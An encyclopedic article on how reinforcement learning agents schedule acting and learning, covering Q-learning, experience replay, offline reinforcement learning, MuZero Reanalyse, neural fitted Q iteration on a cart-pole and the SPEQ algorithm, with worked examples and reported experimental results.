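# Offline and Online Learning Phases in Reinforcement Learning Agents

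## Acting, learning and the ways to schedule them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, works out by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, which may be physical (a robot's workshop) or simulated (a video game), and learns by changing how it acts based on what happened. Introductory accounts usually present acting and learning as one loop of acting, observing and adjusting. An agent can also gather experience all day and learn from it overnight, learn on one machine while copies of it act on others, or learn from someone else's records and act only once training has ended. These schedules differ in the experience and computation they use, and they may differ in how good and how safe the resulting agent is.

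### A world of five cells

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Five cells stand in a column. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, s1, s2 and s3 from top to bottom, and moves up or down at each step. Entering the bottom cell ends the episode (one complete attempt) with a reward of 1. Entering the top cell ends it with a reward of 0, and every other move also earns 0. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, its actions are the moves up and down, and its reward is the number it receives after each move. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy here is always to move down.

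The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that heads straight down earns a return of 1 from s3, 0.9 from s2 and 0.81 from s1. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest expected return in each cell.

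It starts without those numbers, and Q-learning is a way of estimating them from experience. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and landed in state s′. It then revises one entry in its table of estimates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, so max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. This term is zero if s′ ends the episode. The reward plus the discounted maximum is the target, and the bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate. The step size η (eta), between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the update closes.

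Murphy's worked example starts with every entry at zero and η = 1. In the first episode nothing changes until the last move, from s3 into the goal, which sets the value of going down from s3 to 1. In the second episode the step from s2 to s3 has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1, so the value of going down from s2 becomes 0.9. Going down from s1 reaches its correct value of 0.81 only in the third episode. If the agent had stored the moves of the first episode and applied the same update to them from last to first, it would have had all three values before acting again. The basic attraction of learning from stored experience is that a little more computation can replace a lot of acting.

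Information travels backwards here because each target contains the agent's own estimate for the next state, a technique called bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends and uses the return the agent actually obtained. Such estimates vary a great deal from episode to episode, and the agent cannot make any updates before then. Bootstrapping avoids both drawbacks, but an error in the estimate for s3 spreads to the estimates for s2 and then s1.

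### Whose data the agent learns from

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so in practice agents sometimes explore by acting at random. The policy an agent follows can therefore differ from the one it is learning about. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the value of the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions available in the next state. Suppose the agent steps from s2 to s3 and then, exploring, goes back up, a move worth 0.81 when the other values are correct. SARSA's target for the step from s2 is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. Q-learning's target is still 0.9, because it uses the value of the best action in s3.

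SARSA therefore needs on-policy data, which come from the policy being trained. Q-learning can also use off-policy data, which come from a different or older policy; Murphy mentions logs from an existing system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. This difference determines which schedules an agent can use. On-policy data go out of date as soon as the policy changes, and François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) warn in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy methods usually become biased when they use stored experience. An agent that acts for a long time before learning needs either an off-policy method or some correction for the mismatch between the policy that collected the data and the one being trained.

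### Networks, replay and forgetting

A table with one entry per state and action is unworkable for a robot's camera images, so larger agents replace it with a neural network, whose adjustable weights produce an estimate for any input. Each update to the weights changes the estimates for many states at once, which creates two problems that the table did not have.

The first problem is instability. Murphy describes a standard counterexample, due to Baird, with seven states in which every reward is zero. The true values are therefore all zero, and the linear function used to estimate them could represent them exactly. The data come from a policy that takes one of the two actions a seventh of the time, while the policy under evaluation always takes it. Bootstrapped updates on these data drive the function's weights towards infinity. Researchers call the combination of function approximation,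 bootstrapping and off-policy data the "deadly triad". It does not always cause divergence, and many successful agents use all three.

The second is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. A robot that trains on stairs for a week may overwrite the weights that let it cross gravel. The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the agent draws random samples for its updates. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), this rehearsal keeps the agent from forgetting early data. Random sampling also makes training more stable than learning from consecutive observations, which closely resemble each other, and the buffer lets the agent reuse each experience in many updates.

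The number of learning updates per step of acting, called the update-to-data ratio or replay ratio, is a separate setting. Standard off-policy methods keep it at about 1 to avoid overfitting, as *R2R2* (2026) notes, while recent ones go to around 20. Sources disagree about how far it can rise without hurting performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which performance fell once the ratio passed a modest threshold, whereas *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* cites recent studies that raised it tenfold with no loss. Newer safeguards that the older agents lacked, such as normalisation layers and ensembles of value estimates, probably explain much of the difference in results. The best ratio also depends on the task. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*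 (2026), higher ratios consistently helped on the Atari game BankHeist, while performance on Breakout peaked at low ones.

### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" has two senses in this literature, and texts often switch between them. It can describe a phase in which an agent stops gathering data and learns for a while from what it has stored, after which it may go back to acting. It can also describe a whole problem, called offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent must learn its entire policy from a fixed dataset and acts only after training is over. This problem is the limiting case of the first sense, a single offline phase with no return to data-gathering. Both senses appear in Murphy's chapter headings, as "background (offline) planning" and "offline RL".

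The term "batch" is also ambiguous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the older name "batch reinforcement learning" because it can also mean a method that consumes one batch of data, updates, and then collects another. Earlier authors had tried to clarify the term by distinguishing "pure" from "growing" batch learning, but the confusion persisted, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats the warning. "Off-policy" is a different distinction, since it describes where data come from and does not specify whether more will arrive.

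The distinction matters because it affects whether an agent can correct its mistakes during training. Suppose that the stored data on the five cells contain no upward move from s3, and that a network wrongly estimates the value of this move as 1.5, more than any return the game allows. The Q-learning update uses the maximum estimated value at s3, so it raises the value of going down from s2 to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. An agent in an offline phase will go up from s3 when it next acts, receive far less than 1.5, and correct its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't make this correction during training, so the error remains when the policy is put to use. Levine and colleagues accordingly describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions about actions that differ from those in the data.

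### Five schedules

Levine and colleagues describe Q-learning methods as a single algorithm with two parameters. S is the number of acting steps in each round, and G is the number of learning updates that follow. Classic Q-learning sets both to 1 and keeps only the latest experience. Fitted Q-iteration collects a whole batch and then updates until learning has converged. Offline reinforcement learning sets S to 0 and fills the experience buffer in advance.

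The description of the dials assumes that acting and learning take turns, but they can also happen at the same time. *Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind software framework that builds an agent from an actor, a learner and a dataset between them. The same parts can run in lockstep or as independent processes on many machines, and removing the actor leaves an offline learner. Five schedules cover most of what researchers do.

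| Schedule | What it needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Update at every step, then discard the experience | Updates fast enough to keep pace with the environment; hardly any memory | Poor use of each experience; instability from similar consecutive data; forgetting |
| Update from a buffer while acting | Memory for past experience; a method that tolerates off-policy data | Overfitting to old data and unstable value estimates when the update-to-data ratio is high |
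| Alternate long phases of acting and learning | Storage for whole phases; computation in bursts; ideally a test for each new policy | Slow reaction to change; errors that grow until new data arrive |
| Act and learn at once on separate machines | Several machines, fast links and control over their relative speeds | Data from outdated policies; larger differences between runs |
| Learn from fixed data only | A dataset that covers good behaviour; safeguards against unfamiliar actions | Overvalued actions that no new experience corrects; no exploration |

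The boundaries between offline and online phases are unclear. DQN, the 2015 program that learned Atari games from screen images, updates from a buffer while acting, but it keeps the network that supplies its targets fixed for a set number of updates at a time. François-Lavet and colleagues point out that each such stretch amounts to one round of fitted Q-learning, so DQN learns in phases even though it plays continuously. Long phases can also follow one another. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a scheme in which logs from an existing controller train a first policy, that policy's logs train a second, and so on. The Collect and Infer proposal bases agent design on a similar alternation. When acting and learning run on separate machines, the characteristic difficulty is staleness, the number of versions by which the policy that produced the data lags behind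 the one in training.

### What the evidence has to settle

Separating acting from learning cannot produce a better final policy for the five cells. Tabular Q-learning provably reaches the best policy from any source of data, provided that every action in every state keeps recurring and the step size shrinks suitably, so the schedule affects only how quickly it gets there. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, so with them the schedule may also change the final policy. In experiments, an agent with long learning phases often also makes more updates or keeps more data, and a fair comparison has to hold these equal before it credits the separation itself.

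Then there is the price, in data, computation and delay. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured the exchange between the first two for three algorithms on simulated control tasks. Writing σ for the update-to-data ratio, they found that the data needed to reach a given performance follow

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

where D_min is an amount that no extra learning can replace, and α and β are constants fitted to the task. Raising σ thus saves less and less data, while the computation needed to reach the same performance grows. These curves assume that the experimenter retunes the step size and the number of samples per update for each ratio; raising the ratio alone can make performance worse. Which point on the curve is best depends on prices. An hour of a robot's time may cost far more than an hour of computing, and in a fast simulator the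 reverse can hold. Delay is harder to put on the same scale. It covers the time that training takes and also the time before a lesson reaches behaviour: an agent that learns only at night can repeat one mistake all day.

An agent can do harm both while it explores and after deployment, when it acts for its users. Learning from recorded data avoids the harm from exploration during training. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a partly trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients. A separate learning phase also makes it possible to test a new policy before it replaces the one in use, whereas an agent that changes at every step has no fixed policy to test. However, a policy that has never acted may meet situations that its data did not contain, and its first mistakes then happen while people are relying on it.

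## Replaying and reanalysing stored experience

In experience replay, an agent trains repeatedly on the contents of its replay buffer. This requires memory and computation but no additional interaction with the environment. How much the agent gains depends on which experiences it replays, in what order, and with what training targets.

### Three transitions, used more than once

For example, an agent moves along a chain of states from A to B to C and then to a goal. Only the move from C to the goal earns a reward, which is 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and the values of all three states start at 0. The agent goes through the chain once and stores three transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

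One pass over these transitions in order changes only C, which moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. A and B stay at 0 because the state after each still had a value of 0 when they were updated. An agent without a buffer would have to walk the chain again to learn more, but an agent with one can make a second pass immediately. In that pass, B's target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B rises to 0.225, and C rises to 0.75. A's value first changes in the third pass.

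| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass in order | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three passes in order | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| One pass in reverse | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Three passes in reverse | 0.405 | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Correct values | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A single pass in reverse brings A to the same value with three updates instead of nine, because each state is updated just after the one that follows it. *Lecture 7* (Brunskill, 2022) gives students a similar exercise. An agent moves from s3 to s2, stays there for one step, then moves to s1 and earns a reward of 1 on leaving s1. With a step size of 1 and no discounting, one pass in order gives only s1 its correct value of 1. Replaying the move from s2 to s1 and then the move from s3 to s2 corrects the other two values, while the opposite order leaves s3 at 0.

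Theorists have derived bounds on how much data Q-learning needs with reverse replay, but according to *Multiscale replay* (2026), nobody has thoroughly investigated which way of sampling a buffer gives the fastest convergence.

### Stored records and learned models

The name "experience replay" and the basic method come from Lin (1992), *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Lin tested his agents in a simulated world with food, obstacles and moving enemies. He considered it wasteful to discard an experience after one use, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, are harmful to obtain. His agents instead replayed recent sequences of moves from last to first. The abstract of an earlier paper, Lin (1991), *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, reports that replay and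 two other extensions sped up learning and in many cases raised final performance.

An agent can also condense its experience into a model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, a family of agents that do this. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model and then takes k hypothetical steps in which the model supplies the outcome. The agent applies the same learning rule to both kinds of step.

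Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9-cell maze with a reward only at the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps per real step (k = 100), the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent with k = 0 had learned only the last move before the goal, as in the first pass along the chain. The agent with k = 100, which had made about a hundred times as many updates per real step, already had a policy for much of the maze. By the end of that trip, its policy extended almost back to the start.

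The extra updates help only while the stored records match the environment. Lin warned that replay can do harm if the environment's laws change, and Sutton measured the effect by altering the maze. When he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, two Dyna agents based on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 further steps. An older design that kept its policy separate from its value estimates earned almost no further reward. In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old route intact. Only one agent found the shortcut, using an exploration bonus that grew with the square root of the time since it had last tried an action in a given state. The other agents had no record of the shortcut, so they could not discover it through further updates from their models.

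Lin also thought it wasteful for Dyna to start its hypothetical steps from random states, many of which the agent would never encounter. He proposed planning from states the agent had actually visited, which MuZero later did on a far larger scale.

### What replay did for DQN

DQN brought replay to large neural networks. It stored the most recent transitions and drew a random batch of them for each update. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that this is a form of off-policy learning, one part of the deadly triad. Replay therefore avoids the instability caused by similar consecutive data but adds another source of instability.

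DQN's developers measured the net effect of replay by training agents with and without it. They also trained agents with and without the target network, the frozen copy that supplies the learning targets, and ran every combination on five Atari games for 10 million frames. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) reproduces the rounded scores. Each score is the agent's highest average in periodic tests.

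| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Adding replay to an agent that already had a target network multiplied its score by about 30 on Breakout and by between 2.5 and 7 on the other games. Replay alone also beat the target network alone on every game except Seaquest. These 2015 results come from short training runs of one design, and they don't separate the effect of using each transition several times from the effect of mixing up the order.

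### What to keep and what to draw

Later work asked whether every stored transition deserves an equal chance. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) gave more draws to transitions with a large gap between the agent's estimate and its target. In the usual form, transition i comes up with probability P(i), and a weight wᵢ scales its update:

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α and wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

Here pᵢ is the size of the gap, N is the number of stored transitions, and α and β set the strength of the preference and of the correction. If a buffer holds two transitions with gaps of 3 and 1, and α = β = 1, the agent draws them 75% and 25% of the time and weights their updates by 2/3 and 2. Each then has the same average influence as under equal sampling, but the agent revisits the more surprising one more often and takes a smaller step each time.

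Prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 Atari games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Adding prioritised replay to Double DQN, a version that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, raised the median less, from 111% to 128% on 57 games.

A larger replay buffer does not always improve performance. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likens a buffer's size to a half-life for data, since a larger buffer keeps old transitions in use for longer. When *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) raised DQN's capacity from one million transitions to ten million, performance changed by 0.1%. Because the larger buffer also held data from older policies, a second test adjusted the update-to-data ratio to keep the oldest policy at the same age, and performance changed by −0.4%. Rainbow, which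 adds several improvements to DQN, did benefit from the extra capacity, so advice about buffer size for one algorithm may not apply to another.

*Endpoint Replay* (2026) aims to get the benefits of a large buffer from a small one. It keeps a short buffer of recent transitions and a second, slightly larger one of representative transitions that have dropped out of the first. Simply discarding transitions can break a chain of experience. If the buffer retains the move from A to B but loses the move from B to C, the agent keeps using B's value as a target for A without ever training B's value. The method is designed to reduce the errors this causes. In a simulated pinball game it performed comparably to a buffer 50 times larger, and it was competitive with both large and small buffers across several environments, including 12 Atari games.

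A change that takes less computation is to shuffle the buffer and work through it, using each transition once per pass, because independent random draws repeat some transitions and miss others. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Fujita in which the known theoretical advantages of shuffling carried over to reinforcement learning.

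Replay is also used to train language models. *EFRame* (2025) builds on GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. EFRame generates additional answers, filters them and replays the valuable ones from a buffer. Without this buffer, it performed worse than plain GRPO. The developers think this happened because the best answers are often ones the model rarely produces, so a single update towards them is soon overwritten and leaves the model less certain than before. The test removed the buffer from a method designed around it, so it provides little evidence about whether adding replay alone would improve GRPO.

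### New targets for old positions

The methods above determine which stored transitions the agent replays, while others change what it learns from them. Hindsight experience replay, from 2017, replaces the goal of a stored attempt. If a robot pushes a block to the wrong spot, it can learn from the attempt as though that spot had been the goal.

MuZero Reanalyse keeps the record and recomputes the targets. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a model of its game and plans with it before each move. Its planning method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries sequences of moves in the model and returns more often to the promising ones. The share of visits that each possible first move receives is usually a better guide to play than the network's immediate guess, so the network trains to match it. In the original program these targets date from the moment of play, when the network may have been much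 weaker. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced a version that refreshes them, and Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, extended it to a wide range of data budgets. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a stretch of old play from its buffer, with the observations, actions and rewards that it recorded.
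2. The current network encodes the old positions, and a new search runs from each of them as if the program were about to move. It makes no move.
3. The visit counts from the new search become the policy target. For Atari, the value target adds the real rewards from the next five recorded steps to a recent network's estimate of the position reached.
4. Starting from the first position, the model follows the recorded actions forward and predicts the policy, value and reward at each step. Training adjusts the network to bring these predictions closer to the targets.
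5. When the program draws the same stretch again, the improved network produces a better search, and so a better target.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = Σ [ ℓᵖ(π, p) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓʳ(u, r) ]

where π, z and u are the targets for policy, value and reward, p, v and r are the predictions, and each ℓ measures the mismatch between a pair. The sum runs over the positions in the stretch, with the reward term starting one step later than the others.

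Schrittwieser and colleagues distinguish this from replay, which they describe as several updates towards the same target. The distinction is less sharp for Q-learning, which recomputes its target at every update. In the chain, B's target rose from 0 to 0.45 and then to 0.675 over three passes, but each target was calculated from only one step ahead. A tree search can look many moves ahead and favour a move that the program did not make at the time, provided the model predicts the move's consequences well.

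The 2019 version used fresh policy targets for 80% of updates, drew 2.0 samples per stored state instead of 0.1, and reduced the weight on the value target to a quarter to limit overfitting. *ReZero* (2024) is a variant that reanalyses the entire buffer and works backwards through it.

### Exchanging frames for searches

Choosing a real move and reanalysing an old position use the same kind of search, so a developer can divide a fixed number of searches between them. Schrittwieser and colleagues call the share of training targets that come from old positions the Reanalyse fraction. It ranges from 0%, where all targets come from new play, to 100%, where the program doesn't act at all, a case they call MuZero Unplugged.

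They varied the fraction on 57 Atari games while keeping the numbers of searches and network updates constant. In the scores below, 100% is a human tester's score. Every run trained on a million batches of 1,024 samples, and the last column is calculated from those figures by division.

| Frames of play | Median score | Mean score | Training samples per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 million | 1,331.7% | 4,094.4% | 0.5 |
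| 200 million | 1,006.4% | 2,856.2% | 5 |
| 20 million | 126.6% | 450.6% | 51 |

At 20 million frames, the Reanalyse fraction was 99.5%, so the program ran 199 searches of old positions for each search that chose a real move. Cutting play from 2 billion frames to 200 million lowered the median score by about a quarter. The next cut, to 20 million, lowered it by almost seven-eighths, although it still exceeded the human tester's score. Using fewer frames therefore reduced performance without saving computation. At an Atari console's speed of 60 frames a second, the three amounts of play would take about 386 days, 39 days and just under 4 days without a break.

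The score at 200 million frames was a record, but much of the improvement came from a newer network design and training method. The older MuZero set-up scored 692.9% with the same number of frames. All three budgets used the new design, so they can still be compared with each other. These results don't show how much fresh targets add to ordinary replay, because every run used both. A run with 20 million frames and the same number of updates, but with the original search targets, would help to measure this.

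### When old experience misleads

Recomputing the targets does not change which situations the buffer contains. A program that has learned to clear the first level of a game will spend more time on later levels, but most of its stored positions may still come from the first. If the buffer has no examples of an action in a certain kind of situation, the model can't learn the reward for it, and a new search relies on that same model.

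Replaying an experience many times can also mislead an agent when outcomes depend on chance. Lin imagined an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If an agent has just escaped the penalty and trains on that experience repeatedly, it will come to treat the action as harmless. Schrittwieser and colleagues raise a similar concern about reanalysing the highest-scoring episodes first. This helps an agent learn from rare successes in a deterministic game, but it could bias the value estimates when outcomes are partly random.

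Q-learning can safely replay old, bad actions when it uses a table, but in a neural network each update also changes the estimates for other situations. Lin therefore skipped stored actions whose probability under the current policy was below a threshold. For Q-learning, thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked about equally well, but replaying everything gave bad results. His other method, which estimates the value of the current policy, was more sensitive and did best with a threshold of about 0.2.

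Reanalyse avoids this difficulty for the policy, since the search target for a position does not depend on what the program did next. Its value target does depend on it. With n recorded steps, the target is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿv

where u₁ to uₙ are the rewards that the old policy collected and v is the newer estimate of the position it reached. In the world of five cells, suppose that an exploring agent once went up from s3 to s2, came back down and then entered the goal. The three-step target for s3 is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The current policy goes straight down from s3, which is worth 1, so the old detour makes the cell look worse than it now is.

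A value target taken directly from the new search would avoid following outdated moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with the five-step target at 20 million frames, where nearly all the data were old, and the five-step target still did better, with a median of 126.6% against 115.3%. They suspect that relying immediately on a poor estimate introduces more error than following a few outdated moves with real rewards. For simulated control tasks with very little data, they chose the search value instead because it helped prevent overfitting.

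## Long optimisation phases between periods of acting

Most replay methods spread their updates evenly, making one or a few after each step of acting. An agent can instead gather experience for thousands of steps, stop to make tens of thousands of updates from its buffer, and then act again. If the two kinds of agent take the same number of steps and make the same number of updates, they differ only in when they learn.

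### Collecting data and inferring a policy

*Collect & Infer* (Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues, 2021) argues for a clean split of reinforcement learning into two processes, one that collects data and one that infers a policy from them. They share a memory that holds all the agent's experience. Inference should find the best policy obtainable from a fixed batch of data, while collection should find the smallest set of data from which a given inference method can reach the best policy.

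They write the two processes as operators. The collection operator C runs some behaviour in the environment E and produces a dataset of N runs, D = C(E, N). The inference operator I turns this dataset into a policy by maximising an objective L that depends only on the policy and the data:

I(D) = argmax L(π, D)

The best collector is the one whose data lead to the policy with the highest return J in the environment:

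C* = argmax J( I( C(E, N) ) )

The first maximum is over policies π and the second is over ways of collecting data. The second formula does not include the reward the agent earns while collecting. Riedmiller and colleagues therefore expect that the best behaviour for gathering data may be quite different from the best behaviour for the task. In the five-cell world, an agent that always moves down never learns the top cell's reward. One trip to the top would reveal it, but the trip earns nothing, so an agent judged on its reward during learning has a reason to avoid it.

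An earlier agent, Scheduled Auxiliary Control, worked partly in this way. It learned several side tasks along with its main one, and a scheduler chose which of the resulting policies to run next, with the aim of collecting useful data. The agent learned the final solution off-policy from the data the side policies produced, and that solution did not include the side policies themselves.

*Collect & Infer* is a position paper that reports no experiments of its own, and it concedes that finding the best collector may be intractable, so practical agents need rules of thumb. Ignoring the reward earned during collection makes sense for a robot in a laboratory, but less sense for a system that must serve users while it learns. The split is also mainly conceptual, since Riedmiller and colleagues allow the two processes to run at the same time, which brings the agent close to ordinary online learning.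 Their argument supports designing the two processes separately, but experiments are needed to determine whether they should also run at different times.

### Fitted Q iteration on a real cart and pole

In 2005, Riedmiller published neural fitted Q iteration (NFQ), an algorithm with long learning phases. NFQ takes a fixed set of stored transitions and uses the current network to compute a new Q-learning target for each. It then trains a network on these targets by ordinary supervised learning, and computes the next set of targets only when this training is finished. Earlier algorithms changed the network after each transition, which also changed the targets for all the other transitions. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) gives the change to whole batches as the main reason why NFQ was more stable.

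On the chain from A to B to C, the first round of targets gives C its value of 1, the second gives B 0.9 and the third gives A 0.81, if the network fits each set of targets exactly. A task with long routes to the goal therefore needs many rounds.

Lange and colleagues updated the algorithm and tested it on a physical machine built from standard industrial parts. A motor drives a cart along a rail, and the agent must swing up a pole that hangs from the cart and then balance it. A command takes about 100 milliseconds to have a measurable effect, so the agent's input includes its last six states and actions. After each episode of up to 400 steps, the agent stops and runs four rounds of optimisation, with eight passes over the data in each.

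In five independent runs, the agent found its best policy after 93 episodes on average. Earlier work on a similar task had reported 392 episodes, though these were half as long. The first 120 episodes took about 40 minutes of interaction and less than two hours in total, including tests and updates. Because every round covers all the stored data, the pauses get longer as the buffer grows. A run of 500 episodes lasted about 16 hours, and the machine was moving for less than six of them. The pauses also affected the difficulty of the task. Early on, the pole was often still swinging when the next test began, which made the swing-up easier. By about episode 200, the update took so long that the pole had come to rest before the next test.

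After finding a good policy, Lange and colleagues measured how much alternating between acting and optimisation had contributed beyond the data. They trained new networks on the 134 episodes from one run, without any further acting. Three repetitions reached similarly good performance after 64 to 80 rounds, which roughly matches the 45 to 70 steps that the best recorded attempts needed to reach a stable position. One of the resulting policies took 76 steps to stabilise the pole and kept it 1.22 degrees from upright on average, compared with 71 steps and 1.24 degrees for the policy trained while acting. These differences are within the measured variation, but they suspect that the policy trained while acting swung the pole up faster because the agent had seen the results of its own mistakes.

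One uninterrupted optimisation phase could recover almost the whole policy, but it needed data that only alternating between acting and optimising had provided, since random actions would rarely have brought the pole upright. The uninterrupted phase was also harder to manage. It used a step size ten times smaller, two of the three repetitions got clearly worse within 400 rounds, and choosing a policy still required trying candidates on the machine.

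Lange and colleagues also reused the stored data to train a policy for the opposite task, bringing a swinging pole to rest. They recomputed the cost of each transition and trained the policy in 40 rounds, with no new interaction. Riedmiller and colleagues had hoped for this kind of reuse.

Lange and colleagues ran other tests on the same machine that bear on their claim about collecting behaviour. When they removed the part of the cost function that guides the pole upwards, one of five runs never reached the upright position in 300 episodes, and the other four needed 162 episodes on average. With a single recorded success added to the initial data, two runs needed only 72 and 107 episodes, so the contents of the buffer mattered a great deal. With the guiding costs in place, however, a single run with no random actions learned about as fast as one with 10% random actions, and its policy eventually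 balanced the pole more steadily than any from the main runs. In that run, the task policy collected good data without added randomness.

### Saving up updates: SPEQ

In NFQ2.0 almost all learning happens between episodes. Romeo, Macaluso and colleagues (2025), in *SPEQ*, combined steady learning during acting with occasional long phases. They started from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm that trains a policy network together with two value networks that estimate the Q-function. Their version works as follows:

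1. The agent takes one step and stores the transition.
2. It draws a batch from the buffer and updates both value networks and the policy once.
3. After every 10,000 steps it stops acting, which freezes the buffer, and makes 75,000 updates of the value networks. The policy does not change in the meantime.
4. It updates the policy once and starts acting again.

During training, dropout switches off random parts of the value networks, which helps limit overestimated values. The schedule is meant to give each update more data to learn from. An agent with a constant update-to-data ratio of 20 makes 20 updates after every step, although only one new transition has arrived since the last 20. Romeo and colleagues prefer to let the buffer grow before making most of the updates. In its first 10,000 steps, an agent with a constant ratio of 9 makes 90,000 updates, half of them before the buffer holds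 5,000 transitions. Their agent makes 85,000 updates, of which 75,000 sample from all 10,000 transitions.

They compared it with SAC and with two algorithms designed for high ratios. DroQ uses dropout and two value networks, and REDQ uses a large ensemble of value networks. Each algorithm ran for 300,000 steps on each of four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where simulated bodies learn to walk or hop. The scores are averages over five runs per task.

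| Algorithm | Updates per step of acting | Network updates (millions) | Training time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 0.9 | 91 | 2,894 ± 1,117 |
| SPEQ | 8.5 on average | 5.4 | 462 | 4,730 ± 871 |
| DroQ | 20 | 12.3 | 963 | 4,673 ± 982 |
| REDQ | 20 | 120 | 2,100 | 4,923 ± 806 |

The third column counts each network separately. SPEQ makes the same 0.9 million updates as SAC, plus 4.5 million to its two value networks during 30 long phases. SPEQ scored about the same as DroQ with 56% fewer updates and in 52% less time. REDQ scored 4% more than SPEQ, with 22 times as many updates and four and a half times the training time. (Romeo and colleagues write that REDQ makes about 60 times as many updates, which does not match their table.) Five runs per task, with such wide spreads, are too few to rank the top three. SPEQ's advantage over SAC is much larger, but SPEQ took five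 times as long to train.

Romeo and colleagues also ran DroQ with fewer updates per step, because these results alone could mean that 20 is more than the tasks need. At 9 updates per step, DroQ made roughly as many updates as SPEQ from the same amount of experience but scored significantly lower, which is direct evidence that the timing of updates matters even when their number does not change. DroQ scored lower still at 2 and 3 updates per step.

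The comparison favours SPEQ in one respect. Romeo and colleagues tried about a hundred combinations of phase length and interval, whereas DroQ was designed for 20 updates per step. Rybkin and colleagues found that an algorithm may need a new step size and batch size for each ratio of updates to steps, so a DroQ tuned for 9 updates per step might close some of the gap.

Another test gave every algorithm the same number of network updates as SPEQ but did not fix the amount of experience. DroQ and REDQ scored close to zero, but this is weaker evidence about timing, because an algorithm that makes 20 updates per step reaches the limit after much less acting. SAC's result is more informative. With the same number of updates, SAC could take about 1.8 million steps by the table's figures, six times as many as SPEQ, and its final score was still significantly lower.

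Romeo and colleagues also varied what the agent learns during a pause, using the Humanoid task. Updating only the policy made performance collapse, probably because the policy adapts to uncorrected errors in the value estimates. Updating both the policy and the value networks gave no benefit over updating the value networks alone. In this design, the agent therefore uses a pause mostly to better estimate how good its current policy is, and improves the policy once it is acting again.

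### Why longer phases stop helping

When SPEQ paused every 10,000 steps on the Humanoid task, longer optimisation phases improved its performance up to about 75,000 updates per phase. Beyond that, performance levelled off and then fell. Romeo and colleagues attribute the fall to value networks overfitting the frozen buffer. Without dropout, the agent did worse than SAC trained without pauses.

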